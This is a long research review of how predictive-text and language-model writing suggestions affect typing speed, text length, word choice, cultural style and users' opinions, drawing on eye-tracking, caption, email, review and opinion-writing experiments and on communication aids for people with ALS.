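### Looking without picking

Eye tracking helps explain why people can lose time even when they pick few suggestions. *How We Type with Word Suggestions* (Li and Feit, 2025) tracked the gaze of people who used suggestions every day as they copied and composed text on their own phones. When they checked the suggestion list, they picked no word 68% of the time.

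Poor suggestions explained only about half of these failures. In 43.6% of cases, people typed the word by hand even though their eyes had rested on the correct suggestion. An acceptance rate would count these as rejections, the same as wrong suggestions. A low acceptance rate can therefore mean that people fail to use good suggestions, which a better language model won't necessarily fix.

Li and Feit conclude that how people check suggestions is poorly matched to how well the suggestions perform, and that this slows their typing. Their later simulation paper breaks down the same data by how people held the phone. People typing with one finger saved 19% of keystrokes and wrote 36.5 words per minute, while those using two thumbs saved 11% and wrote 48.7. A higher keystroke saving can therefore simply reflect a slower way of typing.

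### Adding up the seconds

Picking a suggestion takes longer than pressing a key, because the person has to look at the bar, decide and tap. Looking at the bar also takes time when they don't pick a suggestion.

Measurements from these studies can show how the lost time adds up. Suppose someone checks the bar while typing each of 100 words and, as in the eye-tracking study, picks a suggestion for 32 of them and none for the other 68. Each pick supplies 5.2 characters, the average in the experiment by Alharbi and colleagues, and takes the 0.97 seconds they measured. Typing takes 0.26 seconds per key, the estimate Kristensson uses. A failed check takes two eye movements of 0.2 seconds each, to the bar and back.

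| | Number | Seconds each | Total seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typing avoided by picking a word | 32 | 1.35 saved | 43 saved |
| Looking, deciding and tapping | 32 | 0.97 lost | 31 lost |
| Checks without a pick | 68 | 0.40 lost | 27 lost |
| Net result | | | 15 lost |

The person makes 32 taps instead of typing 166 characters, so they save 134 keystrokes, but they lose 15 seconds overall. The successful picks save time, but the failed checks waste more than twice as much. To break even, the person would have to pick a word in just over half of their checks.

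These figures come from different people and keyboards, so the exact total means little. It also depends heavily on how fast the person picks words. If looking and selecting take only 0.45 seconds, Kristensson's estimate from earlier research, the loss of 15 seconds becomes a gain of about two seconds. On the other hand, the table leaves out the time spent reading the bar during a failed check and assumes only one look per word.

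Looking at the suggestion bar less often helps, but only a little. In simulations that Kristensson describes running with a colleague, the best strategy was to ignore the bar for words of fewer than six letters and to type three letters of longer words before looking. This was only about two words per minute faster than typing without suggestions, while the worst strategies were up to eight words per minute slower.

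Longer suggestions have the same problem, because they take longer to read. SpeakFaster, a system by Cai and colleagues, expands word initials into full sentences and offers users up to five versions to choose from. The 19 people who tried it on a phone took about two seconds to select phrases of up to two words, and more than twice as long for phrases of eight words or more. But longer suggestions caused no extra delay in the keyboard experiment by Chitnis and colleagues, presumably because checking whether one word matches is easier than reading several whole phrases.

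The remaining keystrokes can become slower too. When people copied sentences with SpeakFaster, the gaps between their keystrokes were 52% longer than with an ordinary phone keyboard, probably because working out the initials takes thought. Their keystroke savings were 56 percentage points higher, but they typed only about 13% faster, a difference within the margin of error. When they composed their own replies, keystroke savings were still 45 points higher, but they typed about 10% more slowly. Across both tasks, Cai and colleagues found no clear difference in speed.

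### The case for suggestions that don't save time

Participants in Quinn and Zhai's experiment preferred the keyboard that slowed them down, so people may want something other than speed from suggestions. Someone typing a message on a train, for example, may care more about pressing fewer keys than about finishing two seconds sooner.

People also use suggestions for things that speed doesn't measure well. *Typing Behavior is About More than Speed* identifies eight strategies, including completing a word, correcting one and picking the next word before typing any of it. Li and Feit note that people may also look at the suggestion bar to check a spelling. If they then type the word themselves, the check counts as a failure, even though they found what they were looking for. Some of the 68% may therefore be less wasteful than the calculation assumes.

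The evidence that suggestions reduce effort is mixed. Li and Feit cite research in which users found typing with suggestions easier, even when it was no faster. Roy and colleagues gave participants a standard workload questionnaire and found no clear effect of suggestion accuracy on effort, frustration or mental demand, even though the most accurate suggestions saved far more keystrokes than the least accurate. But the experiment had only 12 people at each accuracy level, so it could easily have missed a modest effect.

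Satisfaction clearly increased only at 90% accuracy. Roy and colleagues found no significant difference in satisfaction between 10% and 50% accuracy, though they argue that better suggestions please people even in the lower range, where they don't improve speed. So a developer can't assume that every improvement in accuracy will make users happier, although a very large one probably will.

If people prefer to have suggestions, that is a good reason to offer them. The preference is weaker evidence that suggestions help people say what they mean, because participants in a copying experiment are rating how it feels to enter someone else's words.

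### When each keystroke takes seconds

Suggestions can save time for people who type slowly. In the example above, someone who takes about 0.35 seconds per key, or types roughly 34 words per minute, would break even. Someone who takes half a second per key would save about 25 seconds instead of losing 15. Arnold and colleagues reported that suggestions also gave slower typists a larger boost in speed in free writing.

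But that assumes slow typists look, read and decide as quickly as everyone else. *Typing Behavior is About More than Speed* found that suggestions made slower typists even slower, which suggests that many of them don't. A person may type slowly because they are unsure of the spelling or find the language hard to read, and either could also slow their use of suggestions.

The case for saving keystrokes is much stronger when pressing a key is the main difficulty. Cai and colleagues tested SpeakFaster with two men who have ALS and type with their eyes. The first took part in a lab study after about four hours of practice. He took 3.5 to 5 seconds per keystroke, so even a slow decision about a suggestion could be worthwhile if it saved him several keystrokes.

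| | Usual eye-typing keyboard | SpeakFaster | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| First user, copying sentences | 4.05 words per minute | 6.54 | 61% |
| First user, composing replies | 4.37 | 6.38 | 46% |
| Second user, daily messages compared with test conversations | 8.1 | 10.4 | 29% |

At these speeds, the first user would copy a 30-character sentence in about 55 seconds instead of 89. He took nearly 13 seconds on average to select from the phrases the system offered. That would be far too slow for someone typing by hand, but it is only about as long as he takes to make three or four keystrokes.

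The first user's gain when composing replies was not statistically significant. The comparison for the second user is also uneven, because his usual speed came from 856 messages to family and carers over six months, while his SpeakFaster speed came from 27 phrases in conversations with an experimenter. Still, both men's gains are large, and they fit the basic arithmetic. The second user's baseline was also easy to improve on in one respect. His keystroke saving with his usual keyboard was −14%, meaning he made more selections than there were characters in his messages.

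*Enhancing hybrid eye typing interfaces* (2025) also found that letter and word prediction increased eye-typing speed, with people reaching 6 to 7 words per minute after ten training sessions.

Word prediction does not always help people with disabilities, however. Roy and colleagues describe a 1996 experiment by Koester and Levine in which word prediction slowed down people with spinal cord injuries who typed with a stick held in the mouth. Predictions were worse then, but the same trade-off applied, since a suggestion saves time only if finding it takes less time than typing the keystrokes it replaces. Results from one group of users can't show whether word prediction will help another group, or someone typing at 75 words per minute on a laptop.

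### What an assigned sentence can't show

Copying experiments reveal some words that people didn't intend. In the phone experiment by Alharbi and colleagues, autocorrect made the wrong change 7% of the time it intervened. For example, it changed "sholid", a mistyping of "should", to "solid". People left 36% of these wrong changes in the text, either because they didn't notice them or didn't bother to fix them.

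That is worrying because participants could see the correct phrase on the screen. The researchers could identify the mistakes only because they had chosen the phrase. In a real email, "solid" would look like any other word the writer had entered.

A copying experiment can't show whether a suggestion changes what someone wants to say. Any wording that differs from the given text counts as a mistake, even if the person would have been happy with it in their own email. Roy and colleagues made participants correct every error before moving on, so the finished sentences were identical whether the suggestions were good or bad.

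Copying also removes the risk that a suggestion makes writers forget what they were about to say. Palin and colleagues kept each sentence visible while people typed, so anyone distracted by a suggestion could look back at the sentence and continue.

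## Free writing: length and choice of words

In composition studies, people choose their own words, so suggestions can change what they say. Comparing texts written with and without suggestions shows whether this happens on average, but it is harder to establish whether the change is for the worse.

### Captions with and without suggestions

The caption experiment by Arnold and colleagues is the clearest comparison for single-word suggestions. People recruited online used their own touchscreen devices to describe twelve photographs, mostly of outdoor activities and familiar scenes. The keyboard always showed three suggested words for four of the captions and never showed any for another four. For the other four, it showed them only when the model's probability for its best candidate passed a threshold, which the researchers set so that suggestions would appear about half the time. They excluded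 two people who had written captions such as "people flying kites", which left 1,308 captions from 109 people.

The comparison needed a measure that also works for text typed without suggestions. Arnold and colleagues call a word predictable if the system's three candidates would have included it before the writer typed its first letter. Software can work this out afterwards for any finished caption. Suppose someone wrote "a man flying a box kite", and the system's candidates after "flying a" were "kite", "large" and "red". "Box" is unpredictable, even if the system would have offered it once the writer had typed "b". If "kite" is a candidate after "box", it is predictable, even if the writer typed all four letters with the suggestions hidden. The researchers corrected typos first, because a misspelt word could never match a suggestion.

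| Average per caption | Never shown | Always shown | Shown only when confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictable words | 7.9 | 8.3 | 7.5 |
| Unpredictable words | 6.7 | 5.6 | 5.8 |
| Total words | 14.6 | 13.9 | 13.4 |
| Share of predictable words | 55% | 61% | 57% |

Captions written without suggestions had 1.14 more unpredictable words than those written with constant suggestions (95% confidence interval 0.68 to 1.60), and 0.86 more than those written with confident ones (0.46 to 1.27). They were also 0.76 words longer than captions written with constant suggestions (0.18 to 1.36) and 1.26 words longer than those written with confident ones (0.66 to 1.86). Constant suggestions raised the share of predictable words by 6 percentage points (3 to 8), mainly because people used fewer unpredictable words. The number of predictable words rose by only 0.38 per caption, with an interval that just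 includes zero.

Hiding the less confident suggestions, as Gmail does, made little difference to how many unpredictable words people wrote. The two keyboards with suggestions differed by only 0.28 such words per caption, with an interval from −0.14 to 0.69. A confidence threshold may therefore reduce interruptions without doing much to preserve people's less predictable wording.

Suggestions also reduced typos, which appeared in about 17% of captions written without them and 6% of those written with them. The gap would probably be smaller on an ordinary phone, because this keyboard had no autocorrect. With suggestions, people rated both mental and physical effort about one point lower on a seven-point scale.

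Suggestions made typing faster overall and, as noted earlier, helped slow typists most. Arnold and colleagues modelled the relationship as a straight line:

speed with suggestions / speed without = b + a × speed without

Here speed is in characters per second, b is between 1.35 and 1.66, and a is between −0.29 and −0.14. At the midpoints of these ranges, someone who writes one character per second gains about 29%, and the gain disappears at about 2.3 characters per second, or 28 words per minute. Some of the fastest typists slowed down, but there were too few to tell whether fast typists generally do. The slope may also be partly an artefact, because someone who happened to write slowly in the four captions without suggestions would have both a low starting speed and an exaggerated gain.

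At the end, participants chose the keyboard that had helped them most with accuracy, with specificity and with speed. Across all three, they chose constant suggestions 206 times, confident suggestions 101 times and no suggestions 20 times.

### Skipping and substitution

People wrote their longest captions without suggestions, when they had to type every letter. If they had only wanted to type less, those captions would have been the shortest, so saving effort can't by itself explain why captions were shorter with suggestions. The shorter captions show that people had an easier wording available and found it acceptable, but many used it only when the keyboard offered suggestions.

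Arnold and colleagues propose two explanations, skipping and substitution. In skipping, the writer accepts a suggestion for a later word and leaves out what came before it. For example, someone writing the caption "a tennis player is swinging his racket on a green tennis court" is about to type "green" when the keyboard suggests "tennis". They tap it, and the caption ends "on a tennis court", which is still accurate but omits the colour. In substitution, the writer accepts a suggested word in place of the one they intended, such as "man" instead of "hitter" or "baseball player". Skipping can remove predictable or unpredictable words, while substitution replaces an unpredictable word with a predictable one.

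To see how often skipping could happen, the researchers looked at the 436 captions written without suggestions. They found 488 places, about 1.1 per caption, where the system would have offered the word after the one the writer was about to type. Constant suggestions shortened captions by 0.76 words. For skipping to explain all of that, people would have had to skip a word at about two-thirds of these places, which seems high.

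Skipping explains the results for confident suggestions even less well. Only 228 of the places, or 0.52 per caption, would have had a suggestion above the threshold, yet these captions were 1.26 words shorter. Even the low end of that estimate, 0.66 words, is more than the 0.52 words available to skip. People must also have shortened their captions in other ways, perhaps by leaving out several words at once or by using "man" for "baseball player", which saves a word. Arnold and colleagues say that further research is needed to determine whether their two explanations are sufficient.

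They thought of this analysis only after seeing the results, so it is exploratory. So is their count of colour words, which they made because colours seemed to be missing from the more predictable captions. Captions written with constant suggestions had 0.30 fewer adjectives (0.15 to 0.45) than those written without suggestions, including 0.14 fewer colour words (0.03 to 0.26), or about one fewer in every seven captions.

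These effects may differ in size on commercial keyboards, and Arnold and colleagues don't claim otherwise. Their model was trained on image captions, so it predicted this kind of text unusually well. Participants also wrote only four captions with each keyboard, and might have relied on suggestions more as they came to trust them.

### Seeing where a phrase is going

*On Suggesting Phrases vs. Predicting Words for Mobile Text Composition* (Arnold, Gajos and Kalai, 2016), an earlier study, compared suggesting phrases with suggesting single words. Twenty students each wrote four restaurant reviews of at least 70 words. Two keyboards offered the same three words, and on both, tapping the same button repeatedly entered a phrase one word at a time. The only difference was that one keyboard also showed the next five words of each phrase in small blue letters.

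With these previews, people entered 45% of their words by accepting suggestions, compared with 28% without. This happened for two reasons:

| | With preview | Without preview |
|---|---|---|
| Words in the review that the keyboard had offered | 63% | 51% |
| Offered words that the writer accepted instead of typing | 72% | 56% |

If the previews had only made people more willing to accept words they were going to use anyway, the share of accepted words would have risen to 0.51 × 0.72, or 37%. The rest of the increase, about half, came from people writing more of the suggested words. A usage log that recorded only acceptances could not separate these two effects.

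These figures probably understate how much suggestions can influence writing. Arnold, Gajos and Kalai excluded 19 of the 80 reviews because more than 95% of the text came from suggestions. Those writers may have been rushing through a paid task, but they may also have found the suggestions good enough.

Suggesting phrases instead of single words made no clear difference to typing speed or to how other people rated the quality of the reviews. Eleven participants preferred single words and nine preferred phrases. Participants said that phrases gave them ideas about what to say and how to say it, but that many were generic or trite. They said single words let them write in their "own words". Both keyboards offered suggestions, so this comparison could not show whether single-word suggestions also change what people write, but the later caption experiment showed that they can.

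### Emails with up to six suggestions

In *The Impact of Multiple Parallel Phrase Suggestions on Email Input*, Buschek, Zürn and Eiband (2021) asked 156 people to each write four emails on a computer for set situations, such as wishing a manager a happy birthday. Participants wrote one email without suggestions and the others with lists of one, three or six phrases. The phrases were up to four words long and came from GPT-2, an early large language model that the researchers had trained further on business emails.

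| Phrases in the list | Time per email | Time to choose a phrase | Lists from which people accepted a phrase | Words from suggestions per email |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 196 seconds | | | |
| 1 | 188 seconds | 2.4 seconds | 10% | 15 |
| 3 | 209 seconds | 4.0 seconds | 15% | 22 |
| 6 | 247 seconds | 5.5 seconds | 19% | 20 |

Showing six phrases instead of one nearly doubled the acceptance rate, but people took almost a third longer to write each email. A developer who judged the lists by acceptance rate would choose the slowest one. The emails were about the same length in every condition, at 44 to 48 words.

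Longer lists took more time, but they seemed to help people find a phrase that fitted, since people went on to edit only 18% of the phrases they accepted when they had six options, compared with 26% when they had one. In their comments, 22% mentioned inspiration and 9% said the suggestions helped when they were stuck. Buschek and colleagues conclude that several suggestions help people work out what to say and how to say it, but make writing less efficient.

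This trade-off was different for people writing in a second language. Non-native speakers accepted a phrase from 17% of lists, compared with 12% for native speakers, and longer lists raised their acceptance rate more. With a single suggestion, they took 215 seconds per email instead of 234, while native speakers took 148 instead of 140, but these differences could be due to chance. Non-native speakers were also more likely to say they had used words they would not have used on their own. They felt less like the author of the email, though they typically still agreed that they were.

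A person writing in English as a second language may know exactly how polite they want to be but not how to phrase it. If they recognise the right phrase in a list of suggestions, their words change but come closer to what they meant, so it would be a mistake to count the change as a loss.

Buschek and colleagues also compared how often four-word sequences appeared with and without suggestions. In the birthday emails, one pleasantry mostly replaced another when people had suggestions. Sequences such as "have a lovely day" were 14 times as common without suggestions, while parts of "hope you are doing well" were 4 to 12 times as common with them.

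In another task, participants played a recruiter confirming an interview with someone they had just spoken to on the phone. Word sequences that referred to the call, such as "we just spoke on", were 10 to 12 times as common without suggestions as with them. Parts of "let me know if you have any questions", a line that could end almost any email, were 3 to 10 times as common with suggestions. The researchers ranked the sequences to find the largest differences, so chance probably exaggerated some of these ratios.

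### Do the effects persist with newer models?

Later experiments used much better language models than GPT-2. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2024), 118 people in India and the United States wrote three short essays and an email asking for leave. Just over half saw grey inline suggestions of up to ten words from GPT-4o. These people accepted 12.3% of the suggestions, but those suggestions made up about half of their text (53% for the Indian participants and 42% for the American ones). They also finished 30% to 35% sooner.

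Within each country, texts on the same topic resembled each other more when people had suggestions, by about a quarter to a third of a standard deviation. (The paper also reports a shift in cultural style.) The evidence is weaker than the paper's statistical tests imply, because the tests treat every pair of texts as a separate observation. For example, the 1,104 pairs from Indian participants without suggestions came from only 24 people.

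With suggestions, the variety of words within each text rose among the Indian participants and stayed about the same among the Americans, so individual texts did not become more repetitive. A writer can therefore use a wider vocabulary and still sound more like everyone else. Texts were of similar length with and without suggestions, though the 50-word minimum may have hidden a difference.

*Content-Driven Local Response* found longer texts. Its 126 participants each replied to nine emails on their phones. They wrote three replies by hand and asked an AI system to draft three in full. For the other three, they could tap sentences in the incoming email to get suggested responses, then have the AI polish the result. The suggestions came from Llama 3 8B, a small language model, and did not appear inline.

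| | By hand | Sentence suggestions | Whole-message drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in characters | 303 | 483 | 536 |
| Keystrokes | 322 | 175 | 147 |
| Similarity between replies to the same email | 0.58 | 0.73 | 0.76 |

The increase in similarity persists, but texts may get shorter only with single-word suggestions. Accepting one word can lead a writer to leave out another, but a suggested sentence can add a dozen words the writer would not have bothered to type. We therefore can't conclude from the caption result that autocomplete in general makes people write less.

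The newest experiments are of limited use for this comparison because neither had an unassisted group. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) tested inline suggestions of up to ten words. *Supporting Without Taking Over* (Bui, Salavath and colleagues, 2026) compared inline suggestions with reflective questions for 401 people writing about gratitude. Both used GPT-4o, which dates from 2024 and is far behind the best models of late 2026. A better model might make texts less similar by suggesting phrases that suit each writer more closely, but people might also accept so many of its suggestions that they write even less themselves.

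### Is more predictable text less intended?

The caption experiment is a good test of whether more predictable text conveys less of what its writer meant, because everyone described the same photographs.

"Predictable" there means predicted by a particular model that did not have the photographs as input. Suggestions could have led people to skip words that described the scene, such as "red", "white" and "small", as well as "is", "sits" and "desktop". Leaving "desktop" out of "desktop computer" usually loses nothing, but a reader may need "red" to tell which of two buses is meant.

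Two captions of the same train show how little the share of predictable words reveals about meaning. One caption, with 44% of its words predictable, describes an old brown train leaving a small station beside a baby blue building. The other, with 62% predictable, is "a train pulling into a quaint train station". The first has more detail, but the two disagree about which way the train is going, and predictability doesn't show which is right. A reader might also prefer the shorter caption. Arnold and colleagues had asked for captions that were concise as well as specific and accurate, so leaving words out was sometimes the better way to follow the instructions.

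Writers' preferences also count against the inference that they failed to say what they meant because they used one fewer unpredictable word. Even if all 20 choices of the keyboard without suggestions were for specificity, at least 89 of the 109 people thought one of the keyboards with suggestions had helped them most to be specific.

But the caption writers could not compare their captions with what they would have written without suggestions. The people interviewed for *Reactive Writers* felt in full control and did not notice the suggestions' influence, although they often began judging a suggestion before they had finished their own idea. That study used a deliberately opinionated assistant, so its effects may be unusually strong, but it shows that people can sincerely approve of a text without knowing what the suggestions replaced.

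*Content-Driven Local Response* comes closer to testing intention directly. Before each reply, participants read a briefing on what to say but not how to say it, for example that they were unavailable on the date of a school reunion. The AI did not see the briefing. Two researchers then checked whether each reply covered the key information.

Replies missed a key point 13% of the time when people wrote by hand, 18% with whole-message drafts and 23% with sentence suggestions. The rate was highest, at 49%, for the 83 replies that people had the AI generate without telling it anything. Without those, about 17% of replies from the two AI designs missed a key point. Most of the harm therefore came from leaving the whole message to the AI, and the remaining gap from writing by hand is fairly small.

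Yet only 4% of participants preferred to write without AI, and participants rated both AI designs as better for writing a good reply. This preference was reasonable, since the AI also halved the rate of spelling and grammar errors, but it did not show that the replies contained what they were supposed to say. The briefings were assigned, and getting the date of a reunion wrong would have had no real consequences, so participants may have been less careful than with their own email.

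The experiment in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) was too small to show whether suggestions change only the wording of a text or also its meaning. After seeing an AI system's answer, the 47 participants used more of the same words as the system, and their answers also became closer to it in meaning. Only the first effect was statistically significant, but the two were almost the same size, at 0.29 and 0.26 standard deviations.

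Someone can feel that a sentence isn't really theirs and still find that it says exactly what they meant, so feelings of ownership don't settle the question either. Zhang, Bu and Dhillon (2026), in *Who Owns the Text?*, found that people felt less ownership of text written with grey sentence suggestions, by 0.85 to 1 point on a seven-point scale. But participants wrote an email unaided and a proposal and a cover letter with AI, so the type of text may account for some of the difference. In the gratitude study, Bui and colleagues found that people who accepted more suggestions felt less in control, though they may have accepted more because they had less to say.

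### What would separate the two readings

A shorter, more predictable text may leave out something the writer wanted to say, or it may say the same thing in fewer words. To tell which, an experiment would need to establish what the writer wants to convey before any suggestion appears, without dictating the wording. It would also need to assign suggestions at random and check the resulting text with both readers and writers.

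An experimenter could test captions on new readers using the photographs from Arnold and colleagues, who chose each one from a pair of images that people had described in very similar words. Readers would see both images and a caption, and pick the image it describes. If they picked the right image as often from captions written with suggestions as from captions written without them, the missing words were probably unnecessary for identifying the image. If they made more mistakes, the captions written with suggestions had lost useful information. This would test content better than counting unpredictable words, though it would miss differences in tone.

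For email, participants could write about their own lives and, before starting, list the points they want to make. They would then be expressing their own intentions rather than following a briefing. The list should be in rough notes, because asking for full sentences would turn the task into copying. Making a list might still make people more careful than usual, so the experiment should also include some people who write without one.

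The list can show whether a point is missing, but the writer has to judge whether "seeing you" was the right way to end the email. After they finish, the experimenter could remove some of the accepted phrases and ask them to fill the gaps without suggestions. A few days later, the writer would see both versions, unlabeled, and choose the one that better expressed what they had meant. If they mostly chose the accepted phrases, the suggestions had improved the wording. If they mostly chose their own, acceptance had been a poor guide to what they would endorse. The accepted phrase might influence what they put in the gap, so some people should write the whole email without suggestions for comparison.

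Interviews could add some of the missing detail. *Reactive Writers* replayed each session to the writer straight afterwards, showing every suggestion as it had appeared, and asked what they had been thinking. The same method could reveal that someone had been about to write "green". It works less well for people who read the suggestion before deciding what to say, because they have no earlier wording to remember.

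## Free writing: sentiment, opinion and personal voice

A shorter, more predictable caption can still describe the same photograph. Other composition studies test whether suggestions change the message itself, such as how positive a restaurant review is or which side a writer argues for. In most of these studies, the researchers slant the suggestions on purpose so they know which direction of change to look for.

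### Kinder restaurant reviews

Arnold, Chauncey and Gajos (2018), in *Sentiment Bias in Predictive Text Recommendations Results in Biased Writing*, asked 38 people to write four restaurant reviews each on their own phones. Before writing, they listed two restaurants they had found above average and two they had found below average, and gave each a star rating. The keyboard showed phrase previews like those in the earlier study by Arnold, Gajos and Kalai, but favoured positive phrases for two of the reviews and negative phrases for the other two.

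The slant was mild because the system replaced one of its most likely phrases with a more positive or negative one only if the new phrase was at least 36% as likely. For a five-word phrase, this lowers the average log probability per word by at most 0.2. A system can therefore change the tone of its suggestions with little loss of likelihood, and a confidence threshold would let most of the slanted phrases through.

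Raters then scored the positive content of each sentence from 0 to 2. Reviews averaged 1.22 with positively slanted suggestions and 0.98 with negatively slanted ones, a difference about three-quarters as large as the effect of one extra star. Negative content did not clearly change, perhaps because even the "negative" suggestions were slightly positive on average.

When people rated the restaurants again after writing, their ratings rose by 0.27 stars with positively slanted suggestions and 0.10 with negatively slanted ones, a difference that could easily be chance. The slant clearly changed the reviews, but it may not have changed what people thought of the restaurants. Because everyone wrote with suggestions, the experiment can't show which reviews were closer to what people would have written unaided.

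People also made more favourable comments about the positively slanted suggestions. A developer who relied on user feedback would probably have chosen that version.

### Opinionated suggestions

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, tested the same idea on a public issue. They asked 1,506 people in the United States to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote without suggestions. The others saw grey suggestions from GPT-3, which the researchers had instructed to argue either that social media is good or that it is bad. People could accept them one word at a time.

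Independent judges labelled every sentence. Among people who wrote alone, 28% of sentences argued that social media is good and 38% that it is bad. People with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely to argue that it is good, and people with the critical one about twice as likely to argue that it is bad. (These figures come from a logistic regression, so they are probably ratios of odds. If so, the share of favourable sentences would rise from 28% to about 44%, not to 57%.)

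Participants wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggestions and took only 11.5% entirely from the model. Participants whose own opinions probably matched the assistant's accepted more, so acceptance is some evidence of agreement. But the researchers had to estimate these earlier opinions by asking people afterwards what they had thought beforehand, and the suggestions had slightly shifted the answers to this question too.

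Some people may have accepted the assistant's arguments to save time. On a scale from −1 (bad for society) to 1 (good), each assistant moved the average post by about 0.29. The effect was 0.38 among people who finished in under 160 seconds and 0.20 among those who took four to six minutes. Haste may explain part of the effect, but probably not all of it. The comparison may also overstate the role of haste, because accepting suggestions helps people finish sooner.

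People's opinions also shifted. In a survey after the task, 45% of those who had used the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. Each assistant shifted survey answers by about 0.2 standard deviations, while the posts shifted by about 0.5. The two measures are not strictly comparable, but the posts apparently shifted more than the opinions, so some people probably wrote arguments they didn't fully believe.

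Few people noticed any of this. Only 10% said the assistant's suggestions were not balanced and reasonable when the suggestions supported their opinion, and only 30% said so even when the suggestions opposed it.

### When the writer's view changes too

Jakesch and colleagues did not ask participants for their opinions before the writing task. Williams-Ceci and colleagues fixed this in a follow-up, *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues*, published in *Science Advances* in March 2026. Dolan (2026), in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, describes the follow-up's two experiments, which had 2,582 participants in total.

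In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in education. Some wrote alone, and others received GPT-3.5 suggestions of about 24 words, slanted in favour of testing. A third group read a list of the model's arguments before writing without suggestions. On a five-point scale, people who received suggestions ended up nearly half a point closer to the model's position than those who wrote alone. Reading the list had a weaker effect, so the arguments probably don't account for the whole shift.

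In the second experiment, 1,097 people gave their opinions weeks before writing about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The suggestions now came from GPT-4. People who saw them moved from their earlier opinions towards the model's position, while people who wrote alone did not.

The researchers warned some people about the slant before they wrote and others immediately afterwards, but neither warning reduced the shift in their views. Williams-Ceci wonders whether a warning would have to appear next to each slanted suggestion to work. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, about three-quarters of the people who received suggestions called them reasonable and balanced.

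In the first experiment, opinions also shifted among the roughly 30% of people who accepted no suggestions. A developer looking at their acceptance rate of zero would conclude that the suggestions had not influenced them. Comparisons between this group and others are less reliable because its members selected themselves by accepting nothing. But Jakesch and colleagues found that people who disagree with an assistant tend to accept less from it, so the non-accepters probably started further from the model's position than average, which would, if anything, make a shift harder to detect.

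These results make it harder to decide what counts as the writer's intention. Accepting a suggestion while writing is different from endorsing the text, which means judging that it says what one means, and that judgment can depend on when the writer makes it. For example, someone who is unsure about standardised testing might accept several suggested arguments for it and then come to favour it. After writing, they would say that the essay expresses their view, but a week earlier they would have said that the same essay went too far. The slanted suggestions would look successful in a satisfaction survey after the task, because they had also changed the opinion the writer uses to judge the text.

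Nobody yet knows how long the shift lasts, because the experiments measured only short-term effects. Their suggestions were also slanted much more strongly and consistently than those most people would see in an ordinary email program.

### Indian writers and American suggestions

Suggestions can also fit some groups better than others without anyone intending it. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha tested this in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, described earlier. The 60 Indian and 58 American participants had each lived in only one country. Besides the email asking for leave, they wrote about a favourite food, a public figure and a festival or holiday, all in English. The researchers randomly chose who received suggestions from GPT-4o, and did not instruct it to favour either culture.

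| | Indian participants | American participants |
|---|---|---|
| Average acceptance rate per task | 25% | 19% |
| Time per task without suggestions | 278 seconds | 232 seconds |
| Time per task with suggestions | 180 seconds | 161 seconds |
| Reduction in time | 35% | 30% |
| Tasks in which people changed an accepted suggestion | 63.5% | 59.4% |

(The acceptance rates are higher than the overall 12.3% because they count every task equally, however many suggestions appeared in it.)

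On the usual measures, the suggestions seem to have worked at least as well for the Indian participants. They accepted more of them, and the difference in time savings between the groups was not statistically significant. But the suggestions were a poor match for what many of them wanted to write about. The first food suggested was always pizza or sushi, and the first festival was always Christmas. The first celebrity suggested was never the one an Indian participant eventually wrote about.

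Agarwal and colleagues conclude that Americans got more from each suggestion, but their evidence for this is weak. They divided each person's writing speed by the number of suggestions accepted. Suppose someone writes at speed b without help and each of n accepted suggestions adds g. Then the measure is:

(b + n × g) / n = g + b/n

So people who write more slowly unaided, or accept more suggestions, score lower even if every suggestion helps them equally. The Indian participants did both. The researchers limited the comparison to texts with at most seven accepted suggestions, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

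They also report that Indian participants changed accepted suggestions significantly more often. They tested this by treating 100 random resamples of each group's tasks as separate observations, but resampling doesn't add data. With only 144 Indian and 116 American tasks, a gap of four percentage points could easily be due to chance.

The texts themselves give stronger evidence of unequal benefit. Indian participants who wrote about Diwali without suggestions mentioned worshipping the goddess Laxmi and lighting earthen lamps. With suggestions, they wrote more about sweets, gifts and family gatherings. One person writing about biryani without suggestions described a Malabar style with nutmeg, served with raita and lemon pickle, while one with suggestions praised its "rich flavors and spices". These are selected examples, but across the whole set of texts, suggestions made Indian and American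 writing on the same topic more similar, and moved Indian writing towards unaided American writing more than the reverse.

The shift went beyond the choice of foods and festivals. A program that guessed the writer's country from the leave-request emails was right 82.9% of the time for emails written without suggestions and 60% for those written with them. Always guessing "India" would have been right for 55% of the second group. That group had only 65 emails, so the 60% figure is uncertain. Corrected grammar doesn't seem to explain the change, since suggestions reduced errors by similar amounts in both countries.

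It is much less clear whether the suggestions changed what people claimed to like. Three of the 36 Indian participants who saw suggestions chose sushi as their favourite food, compared with none of the 24 who didn't. The difference could be chance, and nobody had asked those three about their favourite food before they saw the suggestions.

Even if both groups had accepted the same share of suggestions, the acceptance rate would not show that one group got familiar phrases for its own customs while the other got an outsider's description of theirs. Some Indian writers may want a more American style, for example when applying to an American company, but GPT-4o offered it without any information about whether they did.

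### Speaking through a communication aid

When people speak by typing, suggestions affect how they come across in nearly every conversation. Valencia, Cave and colleagues (2023), in *The less I type, the better*, asked 12 users of communication aids to try a language model that could lengthen short replies, answer questions about them and help them ask for assistance. The participants believed it could save time and physical and mental effort, but wanted the phrases to reflect their own style and preferences. Borgula (2023), in *Stephanie Valencia Explores How Large Language Models Can Accommodate People with Disabilities*, describes them as enthusiastic but unwilling to lose their personal expression.

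People's willingness to give up style for speed may depend on the situation. In *Why So Serious?*, Weinberg, Kadoma and colleagues (2024) studied users of communication aids trying to make a joke before the conversation moved on. Some were willing to give up some authorship to get the joke in on time, while others worried that the joke would no longer be authentic. University of Maryland's *The AI That Tells a Joke With You* quotes one participant saying the AI "matched my intentions and also influenced it".

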